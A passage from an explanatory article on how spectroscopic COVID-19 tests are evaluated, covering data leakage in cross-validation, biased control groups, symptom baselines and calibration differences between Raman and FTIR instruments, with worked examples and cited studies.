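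The team then left out one whole patient at a time and found that performance fell "substantially", though they don't say by how much for the linear model. They tried more complex models to recover the loss. The best, a neural network, classified each person by a majority vote of their spectra and was 89% accurate, both for current patients against healthy people and for all three groups. The conventional machine-learning models reached at most 86%. The neural network's three-group accuracy looks no worse than the earlier figure only because a stronger model and the vote made up for the stricter test.

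The network correctly identified 25 of the 30 current patients. Four of the five it missed had severe additional illnesses, and when the team excluded those four, overall accuracy rose to 92%. This figure isn't a fair estimate, because the team chose whom to exclude after seeing the errors. Sensitivity to current infection also hardly changed. The network now identified 22 of the remaining 26 patients and missed four, at least three of whom it had previously identified correctly. This suggests that its decisions depended heavily on a few training patients.

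### How large the error can be

In a tutorial in the magazine *Spectroscopy*, a group in Jena, Germany, recalls a model that appeared nearly 100% accurate under ordinary cross-validation but only 60% accurate when they left out whole replicates (separately repeated experiments). The underlying paper, *Common Mistakes in Cross-Validating Classification Models* (Guo, Bocklitz and colleagues, 2017), used Raman spectra of three types of cell, with nine replicates of each. Guo and colleagues recommend splitting at the highest level of the data. In a patient study, that means splitting by person, even if one person gave several samples.

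The error is usually smaller in patient studies but still large. *Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopy Data for Classifying Cancers* (Blake, Gaifulina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 studies and grouped their accuracies by type of split. The medians below are calculated from the figures it lists.

| Type of split | Results | Range of accuracy | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By spectrum | 5 | 90% to 97.7% | 94.8% |
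| By person or sample | 9 | 62.5% to 99% | 84.4% |
| Not stated | 10 | 80.2% to 99.5% | 96.8% |

Blake and colleagues caution that the studies were too different for a formal comparison. Of these studies, only Wu and colleagues' tried both splits on the same data, spectra of bowel biopsies. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 81.3%, so the error rate tripled. Lilek, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) later compared validation strategies on biological SERS data in *Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopic Data*.

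Keeping each person's spectra together may not be enough, because samples prepared or measured on the same day can also resemble each other. *Leave-one-batch-out cross-validation reveals strong batch effects* (2026) measured this effect. Researchers at Arcadia Science grew nine strains of yeast from two species, dried them on a steel plate and recorded their Raman spectra. They repeated the experiment three times, each time on a new date with new cultures and a new plate.

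They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. For identifying the strain, the median score was 0.79 with a random five-fold split but only 0.32 when they held out a whole plate for testing. Part of this drop has the same cause as in the patient studies, since the random split also put spectra from the same dried spot in both the training and test sets. The plates themselves also clearly differed, because a model trained to identify the plate had a median score of 1.0 on strains that were not in its training data.

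The two species differed enough that the score was still 0.97 when whole plates were held out for testing. This stricter test mainly lowers the scores of models that rely on differences smaller than those between batches, and the effect of COVID-19 on saliva or serum may well be that small. A COVID-19 team could use the same test by holding out all the samples measured on one day, provided each day included both infected and uninfected people.

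### Preprocessing before the split

Information can also leak when the software processes all the spectra together before dividing them into folds. Steps that process each spectrum separately, such as standard normal variate normalisation, are safe. But principal component analysis, scaling each wavenumber across the dataset, and choosing the most useful wavenumbers all depend on other spectra, so including the test spectra in these steps lets them influence the model.

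Choosing wavenumbers is the most dangerous of these steps because it uses the labels. Suppose 50 infected and 50 uninfected people each provide one spectrum, and the spectra contain only random noise at 1,000 independent wavenumbers. Some wavenumbers will differ between the groups by chance. The ten largest differences will average about 0.58 standard deviations. A model that adds up the values at those ten wavenumbers, each with the appropriate sign, will separate the groups by 0.58 × √10 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations and classify about 80% of these people correctly.

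Cross-validation won't reveal the mistake if the developers chose the ten wavenumbers beforehand, because they used data from the people in each test fold to choose them. If they instead choose new wavenumbers in each round, using only the training data, accuracy falls to about 50%. The bias may be smaller in real spectra, which have fewer independent wavenumbers, but choosing wavenumbers from the training data alone still removes it.

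The 2021 ensemble appears to have had this leak too. Its developers selected the 100 of 900 wavenumbers most useful for predicting infection, reduced them to 26 principal components, and then described cross-validation on the processed data. They credit noise filtering and feature selection with a gain of 3 to 5 percentage points, some of which may come from leakage. Yin and colleagues also selected wavenumbers at which the groups differed, and they don't make clear whether they used only the people in the training set. Their figures of 0.87 and 0.90 may therefore be somewhat too high, even though they split the data by person.

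Batch correction, which tries to remove differences between plates or measurement days, can leak information from the test data in the same way. The Arcadia researchers fitted their correction to all three plates, including the one they later used for testing, and acknowledge that the corrected scores don't predict performance on a new plate. Even with this advantage, the score for identifying strains rose only from 0.32 to 0.39.

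Data augmentation creates extra training spectra by adding noise to real ones, shifting them slightly or mixing several together. If developers augment the data before splitting it, altered copies of a test spectrum can end up in the training data. Blake and colleagues found four cancer studies that augmented the entire dataset before the split. The Milan saliva team avoided this problem by augmenting only the training spectra.

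### Tuning and nested cross-validation

Developers also choose settings, such as the number of components or the strength of a penalty. If they try many settings and report the best cross-validated accuracy, that figure is too high because the setting scored best partly by luck. Suppose 20 models each classify 100 people by guessing. Their accuracies will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 20 will typically reach about 59%. In practice, models with similar settings make similar errors, so luck usually inflates the best accuracy by less than in this example.

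The ensemble's developers tuned each of the eight base models until its ten-fold cross-validation accuracy exceeded 90%, then reported the final result from ten-fold cross-validation on the same spectra. The Milan team chose their neural network's structure by ten-fold cross-validation and don't say whether they kept the final test patients out of this step, so their figure of 89% may also be slightly too high.

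Nested cross-validation separates tuning from testing by placing one cross-validation inside another:

1. The software divides the people into five outer folds and sets one aside.
2. It divides the remaining people into inner folds and uses them to compare the possible settings.
3. It retrains the model with the best settings on all the remaining people, repeating every preprocessing step that learns from the data.
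4. It tests this model once on the people it set aside.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 for the other outer folds and combines the results.

With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the software trains 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 models to choose the settings and five more to measure accuracy. This is quick for an SVM but can be slow for a large neural network.

Guo and colleagues used this design to test how much each mistake matters. They always left out whole replicates in the outer loop. In the inner loop, they tried both random and replicate-based splits, and reduced the data either before or within each round. The mistakes made the inner loop's accuracy estimates unreliable, but the settings chosen with and without them performed about equally well in the outer test. A leaky split can therefore still lead to a reasonable choice of model, but it is a serious error to publish its accuracy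 as an estimate of performance on new patients.

The chosen settings may differ between outer rounds, so nested cross-validation measures how well the whole procedure works rather than the accuracy of one finished model. The developers still have to train a final model on everyone's data and test it on new people.

### What permutation tests add

A permutation test with shuffled labels, like the Finnish swab team's, is informative only if, after each shuffle, the researchers repeat every step that used the labels, including choosing the wavenumbers and settings. In the noise example above, shuffling the labels and choosing ten new wavenumbers each time would also give accuracies of about 80%, which would show that the original 80% was no better than chance. Keeping the same ten wavenumbers would give accuracies near 50% and make the original 80% look highly significant.

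Whether a permutation test can expose leakage also depends on how the researchers shuffle the labels. If they shuffle the labels of individual spectra, spectra from the same person no longer share a label, so a model gains nothing by recognising people. Accuracy on the shuffled data falls to about 50%, and the original result looks significant even if leakage inflated it. If they shuffle the labels between people, so that all of a person's spectra receive the same new label, the test can expose the leak, because a leaky split will produce high accuracy even with meaningless labels. The ensemble's developers ran 1,000 permutations for each model and found that every model did significantly better than chance. They don't mention shuffling by person, so the result doesn't rule out leakage between spectra from the same person.

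Both methods depend on accurate records of who gave each sample. If a patient returned a week later and received a new study number, the software would treat the two samples as coming from different people. Nested cross-validation accounts only for the choices made inside its loops, so a team that tries ten nested analyses and publishes the best one has still tuned its result to the test data.

Neither method can detect whether something other than infection separates the two groups throughout the dataset, as happens when they were handled differently, as described earlier, or when the controls were poorly chosen. Leaving out whole batches doesn't always help either. If staff measured every infected sample in March and every uninfected sample in April, leaving out either month would leave only one group in the training data.

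## Choosing patients and controls

A model's accuracy depends on which infected and uninfected people the study includes, even when developers split the data correctly. Hospital patients with pneumonia differ from healthy volunteers in so many ways that almost any measurement partly separates them. Infected and uninfected people who come to the same clinic with the same cough are much more alike. Researchers call the range of symptoms, severity and other illnesses among the people tested the case mix.

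Many COVID-19 studies recruited their infected and uninfected groups separately, which is known as a case-control or two-gate design. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, note that experts recommend this design only for the very first evaluation of a test. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients tend to be unusually sick, which inflates sensitivity, and the controls tend to be unusually healthy, which inflates specificity. The article cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio:

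(sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) × (specificity / (1 − specificity)).

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling that ratio to 48 would make the same test look about 87% sensitive and 87% specific.

Some tests are less vulnerable to the choice of controls. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pooled studies of a test that detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. Leaving out four studies whose controls had never been suspected of having the disease barely changed the results. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% (with a wide margin, 59% to 92%) and a specificity of 99%. People without tuberculosis lack the bacterial DNA whether they are healthy or sick, so it matters little which of them serve as controls. The choice matters more for a spectroscopic test that responds to inflammation,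 because illnesses other than COVID-19 can also cause it.

A large study can have the same weakness. *ATR-FTIR spectrum analysis of saliva samples from COVID-19 positive patients* compared 255 patients with 1,209 healthy people. The patients typically had low blood oxygen, a cough, breathlessness and fever, so a model that detected any serious respiratory illness would have done well. Ember and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that about 36% of the infected patients in the Milan saliva study were severely or critically ill and another 30% had pneumonia. The Milan team also found that its *COVID-19 salivary Raman fingerprint* correlated with clinical severity scales, which suggests that mild cases would be harder to detect.

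### Nine comparisons from one study

The Montreal group's 2024 study of liquid saliva shows how much the choice of controls can matter. Ember and colleagues had two infected groups (visitors to a testing clinic and hospital patients) and two uninfected groups (PCR-negative visitors to the same clinic and healthy hospital and research staff). They trained a separate model for every combination. They averaged each person's repeat measurements into one spectrum, so the same person's spectra couldn't appear in both the training and test data and inflate the results.

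The paper numbers the models differently in its text and its table, so the table below identifies them by their groups. The numbers in brackets show how many people were left after the quality check.

| Infected group | Uninfected group | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visitors (30) | Clinic visitors (174) | 0.72 | 68% | 73% |
| Clinic visitors (30) | Clinic visitors and healthy staff (293) | 0.79 | 77% | 70% |
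| Clinic visitors (30) | Healthy staff (124) | 0.93 | 95% | 83% |
| Hospital patients (23) | Clinic visitors (174) | 0.95 | 88% | 87% |
| Hospital patients (23) | Clinic visitors and healthy staff (293) | 0.95 | 88% | 91% |
| Hospital patients (23) | Healthy staff (124) | 0.94 | 81% | 91% |
| Both (53) | Clinic visitors (174) | 0.76 | 75% | 66% |
| Both (53) | Clinic visitors and healthy staff (293) | 0.80 | 69% | 81% |
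| Both (53) | Healthy staff (124) | 0.93 | 82% | 92% |

Replacing the uninfected clinic visitors with healthy staff, while keeping the same infected visitors, raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.93. This difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The diagnostic odds ratio rose from about 6 to 93, a far larger increase than the average in Lijmer's review, though the size of the increase is very uncertain with only 30 infected people.

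Ember and colleagues suggest that adding the healthy staff to the uninfected visitors improved accuracy because the model had more uninfected examples to learn from. But a model that learned nothing new would also have scored higher. Because the AUC compares infected and uninfected people in pairs, the AUC for a mixed control group is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts. About 58% of the mixed group were clinic visitors and 42% were staff, which gives

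0.58 × 0.72 + 0.42 × 0.93 ≈ 0.81.

The actual result was 0.79, so the easier controls are enough to explain the improvement.

### Severity, treatment and age

The hospital patients were easy to identify whichever controls the team used, plausibly because their disease was more severe. Their average spectrum differed most from those of the other groups, their saliva was stickier, and one sample contained visible tissue. Blood plasma also carries information about severity. Heidarifard, Ember and colleagues (2026), in *Combining label-free Raman spectroscopy and machine learning to identify early biomarkers*, studied 58 hospital patients with COVID-19. Their model distinguished those who needed ventilation from those who didn't with an AUC of 0.83, although it also used age and sex.

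Treatment may also have changed the spectra, as Ember and colleagues acknowledge. By early 2021, when the Montreal group collected the hospital saliva, doctors routinely gave the steroid dexamethasone to COVID-19 patients who needed oxygen. Steroids alter metabolism, and oxygen can dry the mouth. Ember and colleagues say that a future trial would need controls who receive the same treatment but don't have COVID-19. Such controls would also help to separate the effects of COVID-19 from those of being seriously ill.

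Age is a further concern because COVID-19 inpatients are usually older than hospital staff, and the saliva models received age and sex as inputs alongside the spectrum. Including age as an input lets a model use any age difference to tell the groups apart, rather than correcting for it.

The group's latest plasma study, *Combining label-free Raman spectroscopy with machine learning to monitor COVID-19 disease*, shows how large this effect could be. It compared the same 58 patients with 30 healthy controls and included age and sex as model inputs. The models distinguished both the 30 critically ill patients and the 28 others from the controls with an AUC of 0.99. The critically ill patients had a median age of 67, compared with 41 for the controls. If ages in both groups are roughly normally distributed, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.9. Half of the critically ill patients also had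 high blood pressure and 40% had diabetes, while none of the controls had either. Half of all 58 patients received steroids.

Months later, models could still distinguish recovered patients from the controls, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.87. Lasting effects of COVID-19 could explain this, but so could differences that existed before the infection. The study also compared patients with themselves, which is more convincing. Models distinguished samples taken during illness from those taken after recovery with an AUC of 1.00 in 10 critically ill patients and 0.99 in 11 less severely ill patients. Age and chronic disease can't explain these results, although steroids or serious illness of any kind still could.

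### Why the healthy staff were easier to tell apart

Severity can't explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.93, because the infected people were the same in both comparisons. Ember and colleagues attribute the gap to symptoms, since the healthy staff had none and some of the uninfected clinic visitors may have had other respiratory infections.

Symptoms could in fact account for the whole gap. In the group's earlier study at the same clinic, 24 of the 29 infected people with recorded symptom information had symptoms (83%), compared with 217 of 496 uninfected people (44%). If a test simply asks whether someone has symptoms, its AUC is

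½ × (1 + p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of infected and uninfected people with symptoms. This gives 0.70 against uninfected clinic visitors and 0.91 against healthy staff, almost the same as the Raman results of 0.72 and 0.93. The calculation assumes that the uninfected visitors in the later study had a similar mix of symptoms. The infected visitors were nearly the same people in both studies.

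The close agreement doesn't prove that the Raman model detected symptoms. In the earlier study, spectra of dried saliva barely distinguished people with respiratory symptoms from everyone else. Ember and colleagues suspected that some volunteers had exaggerated their symptoms to get a test before travelling or seeing family, which would have made any real difference harder to find.

Storage time is another possible explanation, since the staff samples date from October 2020 and all the others from December or later. It is a weaker explanation for the hospital patients' results, because their AUC was nearly the same whether they were compared with staff sampled months earlier or with clinic visitors sampled over much the same period as the patients.

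All three models with only healthy staff as controls relied on a band at 1163 cm⁻¹, associated with fatty acids, which none of the models with only clinic controls used. Ember and colleagues suggest it may indicate respiratory viruses in general. Staff and clinic visitors might also differ in this band because of their diet or how their samples were stored.

The researchers could test this by training a model to distinguish the healthy staff from PCR-negative clinic visitors who had no symptoms. Neither group has COVID-19 or respiratory symptoms, so an AUC well above 0.5 would point to age, storage or some other difference between the two groups. An AUC near 0.5 would make the symptom explanation more likely.

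### A parallel from recorded sounds

Researchers who tried to detect COVID-19 from coughs and speech had the same problem. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers reporting that sounds could reveal the infection, 44 of them with a performance score above 0.90. They collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, including 23,514 with a positive PCR test. Each volunteer read out a sentence, breathed out sharply and coughed.

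Volunteers came from either the national testing service, which most people used because they had symptoms, or a survey that tested randomly chosen residents. Infected volunteers were therefore much more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones. When the team randomly split the volunteers into training and test sets, with nobody in both, the AUC was 0.846.

The team then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no items about symptoms and asthma. The AUC fell to 0.619. Since guessing gives 0.5, matching removed about two thirds of the apparent accuracy. Training on matched data as well raised the AUC only to 0.635. Some of the remaining accuracy may have come from differences the team hadn't measured, such as the recording environment, but their tests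 of this were inconclusive.

Spectroscopy may lose less accuracy, because a cough recording mostly captures what people can already report, whereas saliva may contain changes they can't notice. But the sound study shows that even a very large dataset, split correctly by person, doesn't protect against a biased choice of participants.

### Enrolling everyone with suspected infection

The best remedy is to enrol consecutive patients. Staff at a clinic invite everyone who arrives with suspected COVID-19, collect saliva before anyone knows the result, and give everyone both the new test and PCR. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* recommends this approach and warns against picking controls from routine records just because their reference test was negative. Such records could include people tested for COVID-19 before surgery or travel, whom nobody suspected of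 being infected.

Accuracy has generally been modest in studies that recruited patients and controls through the same testing service. The AUC was 0.72 for the clinic visitors in the liquid-saliva study, 0.76 in the earlier dried-saliva study and 0.67 to 0.68 in the Finnish swab study by Heino and colleagues.

Easy controls don't explain every good result. Wood's team reported an AUC of 0.90 for 57 people who came to one hospital with COVID-like symptoms, but Ember and colleagues note that the study didn't report their age, sex or other illnesses. In Yin's serum study, accuracy was almost as high when COVID-19 patients were compared with suspected cases (87%) as with healthy people (90%).

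Consecutive enrolment requires many people when infection is uncommon. At the Montreal clinic, 37 of 550 volunteers were infected, so finding 150 infected people at the same rate would take about 2,200 volunteers. A nested case-control design reduces the laboratory work. Staff still collect and store a sample from everyone, but the laboratory measures only the infected people's samples and a random selection of the others. Because the researchers know what fraction they selected, they can still calculate how often a positive result would be right at that clinic. They can't do this when they recruit patients and controls separately.

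### Matching and its limits

If consecutive enrolment isn't possible, researchers can match the groups, as the Montreal team did in its dried-saliva study. Just over 60% of both infected and uninfected people had respiratory symptoms, so the AUC of 0.76 is hard to explain by symptoms alone. This is some of the better evidence that saliva spectra contain useful additional information. But with 71 people, the true AUC could be between about 0.65 and 0.87, even before allowing for the inflation caused by tuning.

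Matching works only for characteristics that researchers record accurately. In the Montreal study, 26% of the uninfected people had another disease, compared with 9% of the infected people, so some imbalance remained. A yes-or-no question about coughing also does not distinguish a mild cough from a severe one.

Matching also discards data, and it fails when the groups don't overlap. For example, healthy staff can't be matched to hospital patients by oxygen and steroid treatment.

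Matching patients and controls on symptoms also narrows what a study measures. COVID-19 causes coughing, so a test that detects the effects of a cough is using real evidence of infection. Matching removes this evidence, so the study measures only what the test adds to symptoms. The resulting specificity applies to uninfected people with the same symptoms as the infected people, who may differ from the people a clinic sees. Researchers should therefore report accuracy both for everyone enrolled and for the matched subset.

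### Comparing the test with symptoms alone

Every study should include a simple baseline model that uses only symptoms, age, sex and other facts a clinic can collect with a questionnaire. Researchers use the same training and test sets for this model as for the spectral model. They then train a third model on the questionnaire and the spectrum together, and measure the instrument's contribution by how much this model improves on the baseline.

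Coppock and colleagues did this for sound, using a test set designed to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The AUC was 0.757 for the questionnaire model, 0.733 for the sound model and 0.787 for the combined model, so adding sound recordings to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03. *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study, reported 83% accuracy with six questions about symptoms and 80% with voice and cough recordings.

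A spectral model can be useful without being more accurate than the questionnaire, provided that its errors are different and that combining the two is more accurate than using the questionnaire alone. Researchers should report the model's accuracy separately for people with and without symptoms. A questionnaire about symptoms can't identify infected people who feel well, so a spectroscopic test that found them would be especially useful.

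### Controls with influenza, RSV and other infections

A COVID-19 test also has to give negative results for people with other respiratory infections. The PCR-negative clinic visitors in Montreal probably included some of these people, but the group didn't test them for other viruses. Few of the visitors are likely to have had influenza, which almost disappeared in Canada during the winter of 2020–21. Heino and colleagues had no information about other infections either.

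Yin's serum study included 13 people with influenza. Even if a model classified all 13 correctly, its true specificity for influenza could be as low as 75%.

Laboratory studies have compared the viruses themselves. *Label-Free Saliva Test for Rapid Detection of Coronavirus Using Nanosensor-Enabled SERS* reports that its method could distinguish SARS-CoV-2 from influenza, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and OC43, a coronavirus that causes colds, but calls for tests with more viruses before large-scale use. *Multiplex Detection and Quantification of Virus Co-Infections Using Label-free Surface-Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy* (2025) measured 11 respiratory viruses in saliva, each at 100,000 infectious units per millilitre, and found that some of their spectral peaks differed.

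These experiments are relevant to a test that detects the virus directly, though patients' samples may contain much less virus. They have little relevance to a test based on the body's response, because adding virus to saliva in a tube doesn't reproduce the inflammation of someone who has been ill for three days. Evaluating such a test requires samples from patients with confirmed influenza, RSV and other infections, ideally collected at the same clinics and in the same season as the COVID-19 samples, so that handling and storage don't differ between the groups.

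Ember and colleagues estimate that they would need at least 150 patients with COVID-19, 150 with RSV and 150 with influenza to develop more widely applicable models and test them on separate data. Their 2024 study had 53 usable samples from infected people. If a model misclassified 15 of 150 influenza patients as having COVID-19, its specificity among influenza patients would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Researchers should report specificity separately for each virus, because combining influenza patients with a large number of healthy controls could hide frequent false positives among the influenza patients.

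## Differences between instruments

A model trained correctly on data from the right patients can still fail on the next instrument the maker produces. Two spectrometers never give exactly the same spectrum of the same sample, and the differences may be larger than the changes that infection causes. In their review *Label-free Raman spectroscopy for cancer therapy response*, Alcolea-Rodriguez, Bresci and colleagues (2026) call reproducibility between instruments perhaps the most critical barrier to clinical use.

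### What differs between two spectrometers

A Raman spectrometer has a laser, lenses or optical fibres that carry light to and from the sample, a grating that spreads the light by wavelength, and a detector with rows of pixels. Each part can alter the spectrum.

| What differs | Effect on the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Exact laser wavelength | Every band moves by the same number of wavenumbers |
| Grating and alignment | The axis stretches or bends, so some bands move more than others |
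| Response of the detector and optics | Bands far apart change in relative height |
| Resolution | Bands become wider and lower, and close neighbours merge |
| Lenses and fibres | The glass adds its own signal, and the light reaches a different part of the sample |
| Noise and stray light | Weak bands disappear into a rougher or higher background |

Laser wavelength matters because the software calculates each position on the axis from it:

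Raman shift (cm⁻¹) = 10⁷ × (1/λ₀ − 1/λ),

where λ₀ is the wavelength of the laser and λ that of the scattered light, both in nanometres. Three researchers at the FDA, Fales, Ilev and Pfefer (2021), in *Evaluation of standardized performance test methods for biomedical Raman spectroscopy*, note that the laser diodes in many modern instruments can differ from their stated wavelength by 0.5 nanometres. For a 785-nanometre laser, that error moves the whole spectrum by about 8 cm⁻¹. A drift of only 0.12 nanometres, for example as the laser warms up, moves it by 2 cm⁻¹.

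Even 2 cm⁻¹ can matter a great deal. Suppose a band has the shape of a Gaussian curve and is 10 cm⁻¹ wide at half its height. Its standard deviation is 10/2.355 = 4.25 cm⁻¹. At one standard deviation from the centre, the intensity is e^(−1/2) = 0.61 of the peak. If the band moves 2 cm⁻¹ towards that point, the distance shrinks to 2.25 cm⁻¹ and the intensity rises to

e^(−½ × (2.25/4.25)²) = 0.87 of the peak,

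an increase of 43%. On the other side of the band, the reading falls by 44%. At the centre it falls by only 10%. A model that relies on the side of a band would therefore respond as if the amount of some molecule had changed by almost half. Repeat measurements on the same instrument can't reveal the error, because they all share it, and normalisation changes the heights of bands but not their positions.

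Resolution has a similar effect on peak heights. The FDA researchers measured resolutions of 12.0 cm⁻¹ on a portable spectrometer and 4.4 cm⁻¹ on the best of their benchtop models. If all the shapes are Gaussian, the widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a band 10 cm⁻¹ wide would appear 15.6 cm⁻¹ wide on the portable instrument and 10.9 cm⁻¹ wide on the benchtop one. The band's area stays the same, so its peak would be about 30% lower on the portable instrument.

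Differences in laser colour have larger effects. A 532-nanometre laser produces nearly five times as much Raman scattering as a 785-nanometre laser of the same power, but it usually also produces much more fluorescence. A manufacturer would normally use only one colour.

Infrared spectra also vary between instruments. In ATR-FTIR, the crystal material and the angle of the beam determine how far the light reaches into the sample, and this depth also varies with wavelength. Two instruments with different crystals can therefore give different relative band heights. Worn crystals, uneven contact with the sample and water vapour in the air add to the differences.

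### Instruments compared on the same samples

*Comparability of Raman Spectroscopic Configurations* (Guo, Beleites and colleagues, 2020), one of the largest comparisons of Raman instruments, analysed data from 35 devices at 15 institutes in seven European countries. The devices ranged from microscopes to fibre-optic probes, with lasers from 514 to 785 nanometres. One laboratory prepared samples of the same materials and sent them to the others.

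The team used the known bands of paracetamol to correct each device's wavenumber axis. They then measured how far the bands of paracetamol and two other materials were still from their correct positions.

| Material | Mean error before correction | Mean error after | Spread between devices before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | 1.58 cm⁻¹ | 0.45 cm⁻¹ | 1.44 cm⁻¹ | 0.24 cm⁻¹ |
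| Polystyrene | 1.20 cm⁻¹ | 1.31 cm⁻¹ | 1.07 cm⁻¹ | 1.52 cm⁻¹ |
| Cyclohexane | 1.33 cm⁻¹ | 1.93 cm⁻¹ | 1.79 cm⁻¹ | 2.16 cm⁻¹ |

The correction looks excellent for paracetamol, the material it was derived from, but the errors for the other two materials were slightly larger afterwards. The "before" and "after" columns don't cover all the same devices, because some laboratories had not measured paracetamol. Two devices also account for part of the increase. On one, the paracetamol bands had much larger errors than the others, so the correction introduced errors into the other materials' bands. Guo and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have measured the materials under different conditions, or that some instruments drifted between measurements. A maker should therefore check a calibration with a second material, ideally at a different time of day.

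Relative band heights also varied widely between devices, and intensity calibration did not reliably reduce this variation. A COVID-19 model that compares one protein band with another depends on these relative heights.

Itoh's team also found inconsistent band positions in an earlier comparison of 26 instruments, described by Fales and colleagues. Many laboratories had probably corrected the axis with a single silicon band at 520 cm⁻¹, which can correct a constant offset but not a stretched axis. Consistent with this, the corrections worked better near 520 cm⁻¹ than far from it.

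The FDA team examined three spectrometers more closely, using the same laser and fibre-optic probe with each. They measured the signal from calcite, a mineral with one strong band at 1085 cm⁻¹. They also 3D-printed a block that scatters light somewhat like tissue, filled narrow channels at different depths with SERS particles, and tried to detect the particles through the surface.

| | Device 1 (portable) | Device 2 (benchtop) | Device 3 (benchtop) |
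|---|---|---|---|
| Calcite signal, counts per milliwatt of laser power | 37 | 476 | 1,590 |
| Electrons needed for one count | 27 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Typical wavenumber error after calibration | 3.5 cm⁻¹ | 0.9 cm⁻¹ | 0.6 cm⁻¹ |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio, particles 1 mm deep | 394 | 434 | 748 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio, particles 4 mm deep | 3.7 | 19.6 | 22.4 |
| Greatest depth at which particles were visible | 4 mm | 5 mm | 6 mm |

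The 43-fold range in sensitivity partly reflects how many electrons each device needs to register one count. Light releases these electrons in the detector, and the portable device needs 27 per count. Multiplying the first two rows gives roughly 1,000, 480 and 2,400 electrons per milliwatt, which is only a fivefold range, and shows that the portable device recorded more signal than Device 2. At a depth of 1 mm, the contrast-to-noise ratios differed by less than a factor of two. Fales and colleagues conclude that specifications alone can't predict how well an instrument will work on tissue.

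The portable device's wavenumber error is more worrying. Even after calibration it was 3.5 cm⁻¹, well above the 2 cm⁻¹ in the worked example. The team took the highest pixel in each band as the band's position, and fitting a curve instead might have reduced the error. But a clinic would probably prefer a small, cheap instrument, and this one had the least accurate wavenumber axis.

### SERS adds the metal surface

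In a SERS test, the metal surface is another source of variation, because it determines how much each molecule's signal is amplified. *Surface Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy for Quantitative Analysis* (Fornasaro, Alsamad and colleagues, 2020) compared measurements from 15 European laboratories. Each laboratory received the same reagents and metal surfaces, with instructions for measuring adenine, one of the bases in RNA and DNA, in a simple salt solution. The six methods used different combinations of silver or gold, particles or solid surfaces, and green or near-infrared lasers.

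Each laboratory measured samples of known concentration to draw a calibration curve, then used the curve to estimate concentrations that only the organisers knew. Error varied between laboratories by 12% to 29% of the concentration range, depending on the method. The two methods with the least variation, 12% and 13%, both used a 785-nanometre laser.

These figures are probably optimistic for a diagnostic test. Only 35 of the 48 planned datasets were usable. Some laboratories ran out of time or had instrument problems, one accidentally measured the plastic film under its samples, and the organisers rejected four calibration curves that fitted badly. Each laboratory also drew its own calibration curve, which corrected for much of the difference between instruments. A locked COVID-19 model has no such correction, and saliva is far more complicated than adenine in salt water.

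The kits came from a single supply, but a product would need new metal surfaces for years. *Advancing SERS as a quantitative technique* (Sloan-Dennison, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which McLaughlin and colleagues changed only the batch of silver particles. The slope of the calibration curve differed by up to 60% between batches. A maker of a SERS test should therefore treat each new batch of metal much like a new instrument.

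### Calibrating the wavenumber and intensity axes

The first remedy is to correct every instrument with materials whose spectra are already known. For a Raman instrument, the usual steps are:

1. Staff record the light of a neon lamp, whose emission lines have precisely known wavelengths. The software fits a smooth curve that assigns a wavelength to each detector pixel.
2. They measure silicon or another material with known Raman bands. This reveals the laser's true wavelength, which the software needs to convert wavelengths into Raman shifts.
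3. They measure a certified glass that glows with a known spectrum under the laser. Dividing the known intensity by the measured intensity at each wavenumber gives a correction factor.
4. They measure another material, such as polystyrene, to check the result.

For example, suppose the glass should be equally bright at 600 and 1600 cm⁻¹, but the instrument records 100 counts at the first and 50 at the second. The software then doubles every reading at 1600 cm⁻¹. This also doubles the noise there, so calibration can't fully compensate for an insensitive detector. Moving the glass slightly can also change the shape of its measured spectrum.

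Paracetamol can replace the first two steps. It has 17 reference bands between 400 and 1800 cm⁻¹, and because the instrument's own laser produces them, the operator doesn't need to know the laser's exact wavelength. *Interlaboratory Study to Minimize Wavelength Calibration Uncertainty Due to Peak Fitting* (Lellinger, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) notes that calibrating directly from a Raman spectrum is less accurate than using a lamp and a Raman material together.

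One study found that even the choice of curve used to locate a band can determine whether a calibration works. The researchers measured neon, silicon, calcite and polystyrene on ten instruments and fitted five types of curve to the bands. They then calibrated each instrument with neon and silicon and checked the positions of four polystyrene bands. An instrument passed if all four were within three standard deviations of the values in a published standard.

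| Curve for neon | Curve for silicon | Instruments that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Pearson IV (asymmetric) | 9 of 9 |
| Gaussian | Voigt (symmetric) | 8 of 9 |
| Pearson IV | Pearson IV | 7 of 9 |
| Pearson IV | Voigt | 7 of 9 |

The only two instruments that failed had poor resolution, and both passed with the best combination of curves. Makers should therefore lock the calibration software along with the model, because a routine update to the curve fitting could move the bands. Lellinger and colleagues averaged different numbers of silicon spectra and found that the fitted position became unreliable when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below about 100. They recommend a ratio of at least 100 for any band used in calibration, or 25 if the instrument can't reach 100.

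### One spectrometer model at three centres

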